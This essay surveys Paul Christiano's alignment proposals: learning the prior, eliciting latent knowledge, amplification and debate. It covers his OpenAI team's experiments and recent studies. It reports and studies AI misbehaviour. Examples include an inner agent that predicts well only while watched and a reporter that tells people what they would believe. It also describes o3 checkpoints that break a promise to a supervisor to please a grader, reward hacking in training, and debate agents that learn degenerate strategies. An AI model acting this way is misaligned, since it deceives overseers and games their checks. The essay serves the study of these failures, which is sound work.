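With enough data, the choice of universal prior should not matter. A prior P is universal if for every other computable prior Q there is a constant c > 0 such that P(x) > c·Q(x) for all x, and any two universal priors eventually reach the same conclusions. With limited data, however, a bad prior can lead to strange explanations. Christiano imagined a programming language in which every character has to be written ten times. Suppose the true explanation of some data is a 200-character program in a better language. Writing it in the bad language takes 2,000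 characters, but writing a 1,000-character interpreter for the better language, followed by the original program, takes only 1,200, so the best explanation under the bad prior contains a better prior.

Christiano worried that the better prior might be an agent. An agent that reasons about why it exists and what it could affect can rule out most possible worlds in advance, so it should predict better than a prior that treats all programs of the same length alike. A network might therefore fit its data by containing an agent that tries to predict well. That agent might behave like the instrumental policy, or it might want something unrelated and predict well only while people are checking. Christiano did not know how serious this problem would be in practice. He planned to start with a prior good enough that no inner agent could improve on it.

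His proposed method is called learning the prior, or imitative generalization. Let D be a large set of questions with known answers, such as forecasts from the last few years, and D* a set of questions about the years to come. Normally one fits a network to D and hopes that it also works on D*. If D were small, a person could study it and then forecast a random sample of the questions in D*. A network could learn to imitate those forecasts on the rest. The network would then be used only on the kind of questions it was trained on, and the person would do the generalizing from D to D*.

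If D has billions of examples, nobody can study it, so the method looks for a few pages of background assumptions, Z, to stand in for it. People judge how plausible Z is, which gives Prior(Z). They also judge how likely an answer y to a question x would be if everything in Z were true, and a model f(y|x, Z) learns to imitate those judgments. The search looks for the Z that maximizes

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x, Z)

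where the sum runs over all the pairs (x, y) in D. Afterwards, people who take the winning Z as given forecast a sample of D*, and a network imitates them on the rest. At no point does anyone have to think about more than one data point at a time.

For example, suppose people give one candidate Z a prior probability of 0.1, and it gives each observed answer a probability of 0.5. A second candidate seems far-fetched, with a prior of 0.001, but gives each observed answer a probability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

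| Observations | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| 20 | −16.2 | −11.4 |

The second candidate takes the lead at the tenth observation. People's first impressions matter a lot when data are scarce, but an idea they find odd can still win if it keeps predicting well.

Sometimes, though, two rules fit the data equally well. Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, published in January 2021, came out of her work with Christiano at OpenAI and explains the idea with such a case. A network has to learn to recognise dog breeds, and every husky in its training photos is standing on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with many white pixels at the bottom" both fit those photos. A network may well learn the white-pixel rule and then fail on a husky standing on grass. In Barnes's method,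 Z is a set of written instructions for labelling the photos. Both rules have the same likelihood, so the choice depends only on the prior, and people find the first rule far more believable. They then use it to label some of the new photos, and a network learns from those labels. The people labelling the photos need not have known beforehand what a husky looks like.

### When Z is too large to read

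A few pages of text cannot hold everything a network learns from billions of examples. Christiano noted that forecasts made from a short Z would be worse than those of a person who had spent years practising on D, and therefore not competitive. He suggested letting Z be as large as a library. Two AI systems could then debate what to predict if everything in Z were true. They would quote short passages to a human judge, who would not need to read the rest.

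A library of trillions of words is too long to write out or to search through word by word, so Christiano wanted a second model to represent it. In the simplest version, this model outputs any word of Z on request. He thought plain text would be unworkable and preferred a tree, in which the model explains a complex object in terms of slightly simpler ones until it reaches something a person can read. But f cannot practically take a whole model as input, so both models would work from a compact code z, and the search would be over codes. People could not understand the code the search selected, only what the second model produced from it.

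Barnes considered another form for Z, a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as a note that neuron 327 detects dog ears. A blind person with only written instructions would have to work through a photo pixel by pixel, but could easily combine the outputs of detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats. The notes would have to be true. A note that mislabelled the snow detector as a husky detector would fit the training photos just as well. Barnes hoped people would reject such a note on seeing that the "husky detector" fires without any contribution from ears, tail or coat. She saw a convergence with Microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge without running the network. She did not know what kind of notes would let a person use everything a network has learned.

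### Objections to learning the prior

Finding a good Z and training f to use it could be much harder than fitting an ordinary network to D, and a search through long texts has no gradient to follow. Christiano suggested having people propose candidate texts, training a model to imitate how they do it, and searching among the texts that model can produce. He felt fairly optimistic because this was a concrete machine-learning problem, and he was glad to have replaced a philosophical difficulty with a technical one. But he said one of the technical problems might make the approach uncompetitive. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later exposition, quotes Barnes as saying in 2021 that they had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work", though it seemed the right sort of direction.

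A second objection concerns the last step, in which a network imitates people on questions drawn from the same pool it will face in use. One reader pointed out that this doesn't make the network safe. Suppose it trains on N answers and then gives 10N more, with a 1/(10N) chance that each answer is catastrophic. It has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that matching the data only guarantees good behaviour on average, and that rare failures would still need something like adversarial training. But he argued that adversarial training is useless to people who can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and that learning the prior was meant to give them that ability. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the problem of worst-case performance unsolved.

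About a year after the original post, Christiano changed his mind about Z and came to expect that it would be about the size of an ordinary network's weights and look much like them. To compete with such a network, Z has to contain whatever the network has learned, and the weights already record that compactly. He had moved away from using a second model to spell out an enormous text, and he worried that finding a Z that people could use might be "just a reframing of the original problem". In April 2022 Geoffrey Irving, a former colleague at OpenAI, also called a Z made of weights a likely endpoint. *Notes on Learning the Prior* raises the possibility that the proposal would then reduce to a version of Microscope AI. I find no answer to this in the formula, since people still have to judge how plausible Z is and use it to make predictions.

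### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021 *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first report from Christiano's new organisation, ARC, restated the problem in a form that does not depend on amplification. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Like the unsafe design of March 2018, the AI picks the actions whose predicted camera images look best to people, so it might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. If the AI correctly predicts the camera image because it predicts the tampering, it has the information people need. To get that information, people train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

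The reporter might learn to translate the predictor's conclusions into human terms, or it might learn to say what a person watching the video would believe. The report calls the second kind of reporter the human simulator, and it is close to the instrumental policy. If people label only cases they fully understand, the two reporters give the same answers throughout training. If people make a mistake, the human simulator does better in training because it repeats the mistake.

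Christiano and colleagues tested a series of remedies, including imitative generalization, by looking for a single plausible case in which each one fails. At best, imitative generalization would give people the most accurate model of the world that training can find, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People could then use it to predict what the camera will show without knowing whether the diamond is in the vault. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

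They also considered favouring the simpler of the two reporters. A translator doesn't need the whole model of human reasoning that the human simulator must contain, but it has to grow with the predictor, so the human simulator becomes the simpler one once the predictor is large and strange enough. Several other penalties failed because of different forms of the same problem, and the report ends without a solution. It does make Christiano's 2020 argument more precise by giving a specific case in which the AI has the relevant fact, people understand the question, and training still fails to favour the true answer.

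### Recent evidence

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tests ways to recover knowledge that a language model has but does not reveal. The researchers trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge, in one case the user's gender, while denying that they had it. They then gave another language model various tools for guessing the secret. The most effective tools in every setting were variants of one simple technique, writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model finish it. Tools that read the model's internal activity also helped consistently, but less.

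This shows that an auditor can sometimes recover knowledge that a model denies having. But it applies only to the easier part of Christiano's problem. The researchers had planted the secrets, so they could check every guess, and a person could easily understand each secret. In his hard cases, nobody can check the auditor's guesses, and the knowledge may not correspond to any human concept.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on whether training produces models that aim at the reward. It starts from the same difficulty as Christiano. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does what its grader rewards behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what the models believed about the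 grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, implying that the grader rewards one thing and the developers or users want the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies do what they believe the grader rewards, the model is seeking reward.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On questions of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the models sided with the grader more and more as training went on. Their preferences between other parties changed much less. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing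 the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it believed the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also tests the method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheats on coding tests. This version shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The method did less well on a model that the researchers had trained to please users. That model still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations, which they attribute to weak training.

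These results make one part of Christiano's argument much more credible. Reinforcement learning can produce a model that responds to what it thinks the grader wants, even against its developers' wishes, and the tendency can grow during training. The experiment also offers a way to distinguish two policies that ordinary training data cannot separate. But it covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and anyone could check whether the model had kept its promise. Nobody asked the models to report facts that people could not verify, so the results leave open whether honest translation or the instrumental policy is easier to learn. The method also depends on the model believing the planted documents, and the researchers are unsure whether more capable models will.

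## How the writing shaped the team's research

Most of Christiano's ideas began as arguments in blog posts. At OpenAI he could test some of them on models and people, first as a researcher on the Reflection team and later as its manager.

### The Reflection team

The Reflection team wanted people to give answers they would still endorse after reflection. In a talk that April, *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) listed it as one of four safety subteams. Clarity worked on interpreting neural networks, Robustness on what can go wrong even when a system trains for the right goal, Foresight on how networks improve with size, and Reflection on training agents from people's judgments. Like Christiano, Irving expected training from people's judgments to break down once AI systems became more capable than people, and he looked to amplification and debate for a remedy.

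Irving led the team first. By September 2020 he had left, and one of the team's papers listed Christiano as team lead. Christiano later said he would probably have gone back to theory sooner if Irving's departure hadn't left him managing the team.

The theory also led the team to work on language models. Irving, Christiano and their colleague Dario Amodei had been studying safety methods through thought experiments and toy models. These methods involved people and machines talking problems through, so testing them properly required machines that could use language. Irving told Filan this in 2022 in the AXRP episode *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*.

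### How the team divided its work

In late 2020 Christiano advertised for one or two people to join the team of seven. He argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, was similar enough to "prosaic" AI that the team could work on key alignment problems without relying on speculative analogies. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 through its API, a service that lets other companies' software use the model. It therefore had a commercial reason to want intent alignment in its product, meaning a model that tries to help its users instead of one that predicts the next word of internet text.

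The advertisement divided the team's effort into three parts. About 20% went to applying basic alignment methods to the API. Another 60% went to tasks too hard for people to evaluate, particularly summarising more text than the trainers had time to read. Weaker models would read short passages and help people supervise stronger models that handled long ones, which is the idea behind amplification. The last 20% went to debates between people and to conceptual research on tasks that nobody knew how to oversee. Christiano thought the biggest open problem there was whether people could use knowledge that a model had acquired in training, which he had described that June as inaccessible information.

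Christiano wanted ideas to start as concepts, become machine-learning prototypes, and end up in products. He saw this process as practice for building alignment into far more powerful systems, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

Christiano's advertisement quoted Yudkowsky calling the team's latest results "directly, straight-up relevant to real alignment problems". Christiano then added in a comment that Yudkowsky still thought the team was pretty doomed. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky believed they were only moving the most important difficulties into the part of the plan that was still vague and speculative. The division of effort partly supports this criticism, because the problem Christiano considered the biggest was in the part of the work furthest from a prototype. Christiano remained excited about the approach and thought it might still work.

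### Learning from people's preferences

The most developed of the basic methods was to train a model on people's preferences. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to summarise posts from the website Reddit. People read two summaries of a post and chose the better one, and a reward model learned to predict their choices from about 65,000 such comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trained a language model to write summaries that would score well. The full reward for a summary y of a post x was

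R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the same model before reinforcement learning. The second term penalises summaries that the original model would have been unlikely to write, and β sets the size of the penalty.

In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a fairly small model trained this way to those written by Reddit users. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Models trained this way wrote longer summaries, which accounts for part of the gain, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a larger one about 65% of the time.

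The researchers also varied β to test the effect of optimizing a model more strongly for the predicted score. The summaries improved at first, then got worse, and eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to summaries that people liked less. This resembles the failure Christiano had described in March 2018, in which a powerful search exploits errors in learned ratings. It did little harm here because anyone can read a Reddit post and see that the summary is bad. For tasks that people can't easily judge, Stiennon and colleagues suggested training AI systems to help with the evaluation, and cited Christiano's work on amplification.

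### From toy problems to whole books

That work was a small experiment from two years earlier. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles. In one of them, the model is given a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to find where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. To find the result after 20 steps, the overseer asks the model where the item is after 10 steps, then where the resulting item is after 10 more. The model learns to give the 20-step answer directly, and the overseer can then use it to answer questions about 40 steps.

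A short hand-written program served as the overseer. To avoid querying it too often, the researchers trained a second model to imitate how it split up questions. With amplification, the main model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as with ordinary training on correct answers, though amplification needed about twice as much computation per question. It required between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the program per puzzle, whereas ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and his colleagues expected this advantage to carry over to realistic tasks, since splitting up a question is easier than answering it without help.

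The experiment shows that the loop can work without anyone supplying answers to the hard questions. But the program never split a question badly, and it received correct basic facts about the puzzle whenever it needed them. The researchers acknowledged that the results do not show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

The project that took up 60% of the team's effort came closer to a real task. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team trained GPT-3 to summarise novels that averaged more than 100,000 words, although it could process only about 1,500 words at a time. A simple procedure cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. At each stage, people compared the model's summaries with the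 text it had just been given, so they could train it without reading the book. Reading whole books would have made each piece of training data over 50 times as expensive.

For the final test, the team chose 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries on a seven-point scale. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. On average, the best model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

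Some mistakes came from splitting up the book. The model summarized a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for a character's hand as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows that the request was for a dance. Wu and colleagues also worried that the model would miss themes that build up through many small details, such as growing resentment, when each detail is too minor to be included in a chapter summary. Errors accumulated from one level of summaries to the next, and training on the whole tree worked no better than training on one small branch.

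These failures are relevant to Christiano's old disagreement with Yudkowsky about how far thinking can be broken into pieces. They are only weak evidence against Christiano's view, because the procedure for splitting the book was fixed. In the scheme he proposed, a person unsure what "hand" meant could have asked another question.

"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" appeared in September 2021, after Christiano had left OpenAI, but he and Jan Leike had managed the team during the project. The researchers described their method as an instance of iterated amplification, except that it used a fixed decomposition and started training with the smallest pieces. They also left out distillation, in which a single model would have learned to summarize a whole book directly, because that model would have needed to take in far more text at once.

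### Debates between people

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) argued by analogy with complexity theory that a judge with little time could settle extremely hard questions by watching two perfect debaters. Real judges are easier to confuse than the ones in the theory, so Irving hired Barnes to study debates in which people acted as both debaters and judges.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported on debate experiments from the second half of 2019. The debaters understood physics better than the judge and stood in for AI systems with superhuman knowledge. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a tricky question, and the other defended a wrong one. One such question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more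 than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

Free-form debates were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of the argument. The team then made the debaters choose one disputed claim at a time and argue only about that. Dishonest debaters responded by using vague wording and later insisting that they had meant whatever was most convenient. To stop this, the team let each debater question an earlier copy of the opponent that didn't know how the debate had gone since. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could play the copy.

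In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described a problem they couldn't fix, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can find.

An example from formal logic shows how one works. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F. He picks an unrelated statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these must be false, but neither debater knows which. He can then defend each with two further claims in the same way, giving four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 claims is false, so a judge who checks a claim at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

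The honest debater can say that a long argument must have a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument, and the judge has no good way to tell the two situations apart. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct long arguments with hard-to-find flaws for every physics question they had been studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how well the strategy works against a new opponent.

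Irving had anticipated a version of this in his 2019 slides. In his example, Alice claims that there are no black swans because Bob is very clever and would have found one. Bob's failure to find one is good evidence only if he is a strong debater, and Irving saw no general way to settle this by argument. The human debates also showed that people can exploit this weakness in ordinary language.

The earlier theory had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic limits, people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check for flaws or robust enough to survive a few. They thought many important decisions could not be justified this way. Amplification has the same weakness, because a question may split into subquestions that the model can't answer, and people may be unable to detect this without inspecting the whole tree of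 subquestions. This gave them a new reason to pursue learning the prior, which was meant for knowledge a model gains from data.

### What the team tested and what it left alone

The influence of Christiano's writing is easiest to establish for amplification and debate, because the researchers named those ideas as the source of their experiments. Barnes and Christiano wanted debate to provide a way to learn anything a model knows, and they also referred to universality and inaccessible information when explaining this goal. The Reddit summarization project is less closely connected to his writing. It grew out of earlier work on human feedback, some of it Christiano's own, and the team treated amplification as a possible next step.

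None of the team's published experiments tested universality, relaxed adversarial training, or the methods for making amplification reliable and secure. The team also had not tested learning the prior by the end of 2020, when Barnes and Christiano wrote up the debates. They were still thinking about the idea, and expected theory or machine-learning experiments to be more useful than further work with human debaters.

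The team never ran iterated amplification in full. In the 2018 experiment, a program replaced the human. In the book summarization work, a fixed procedure chose the subtasks and nobody distilled the result. Both experiments tested whether splitting up a hard task could produce a useful training signal, but neither tested Christiano's argument that a well-meaning overseer leads to a well-meaning model.

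### After Christiano left

Christiano had always expected to return to theory, and he thought OpenAI was not the best place for it. Many of the colleagues he talked to were leaving around the same time, which made staying less attractive. He still thought teams like his were valuable. He saw a reasonable chance that alignment would fail because people did a poor job under pressure, even if the problem was not extremely hard. Such teams would have learned what the job takes in practice.

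The team continued under Leike and became the Alignment team. In early 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions, and made it the default model in the API. With this release, the simplest of the team's methods had gone from concept to product. InstructGPT drew criticism on the Alignment Forum, where one commenter considered it almost entirely a way of making AI more capable.

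Irving kept working on obfuscated arguments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a debate between a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives each a probability. Alice must then pick one of these claims and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

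Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice defends the false claim F with "A" and "if A, then F", he can give each a probability of 50%. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she can only guess whether each probability is too high or too low, and on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find suitable probabilities without using much more computation than Alice.

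However, Alice can lose with a true argument if it is fragile. Suppose her proof has 1,000 steps, all of them correct, and Bob gives each a 99.9% probability of being right. If he treats the steps as independent, he can claim that the whole proof has only about a 37% chance of being right. His error on any single step is so small that Alice has almost nothing to challenge. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore applies only to "stable" arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences. The protocol rejects other arguments, including some that are true. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the original paper's definition of stability.

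Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it solved the cases she and Christiano had described. Her objection is reasonable, because they wanted a way to trust long, delicate arguments from an honest debater, and this protocol rejects many such arguments.

A proof about ideal play also doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play prover-estimator games, and the agents settled on degenerate strategies, some of which exploited weaknesses in the estimator. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind that year, reported more encouraging results. When researchers trained a single model to please an AI judge on mathematics problems, its scores kept rising, but its accuracy rose briefly and then fell. When they trained two models to debate in front of the judge, scores and accuracy rose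 together. However, the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could see which method was working.

### Return to OpenAI

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. Two months later, speaking as a private citizen, he said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

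He wrote in his statement that alignment remained a difficult problem. Developers still use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to maximize reward. He said it had long seemed possible in theory that this would lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they had done, and that recent incidents suggested the danger was more than theoretical. He expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.
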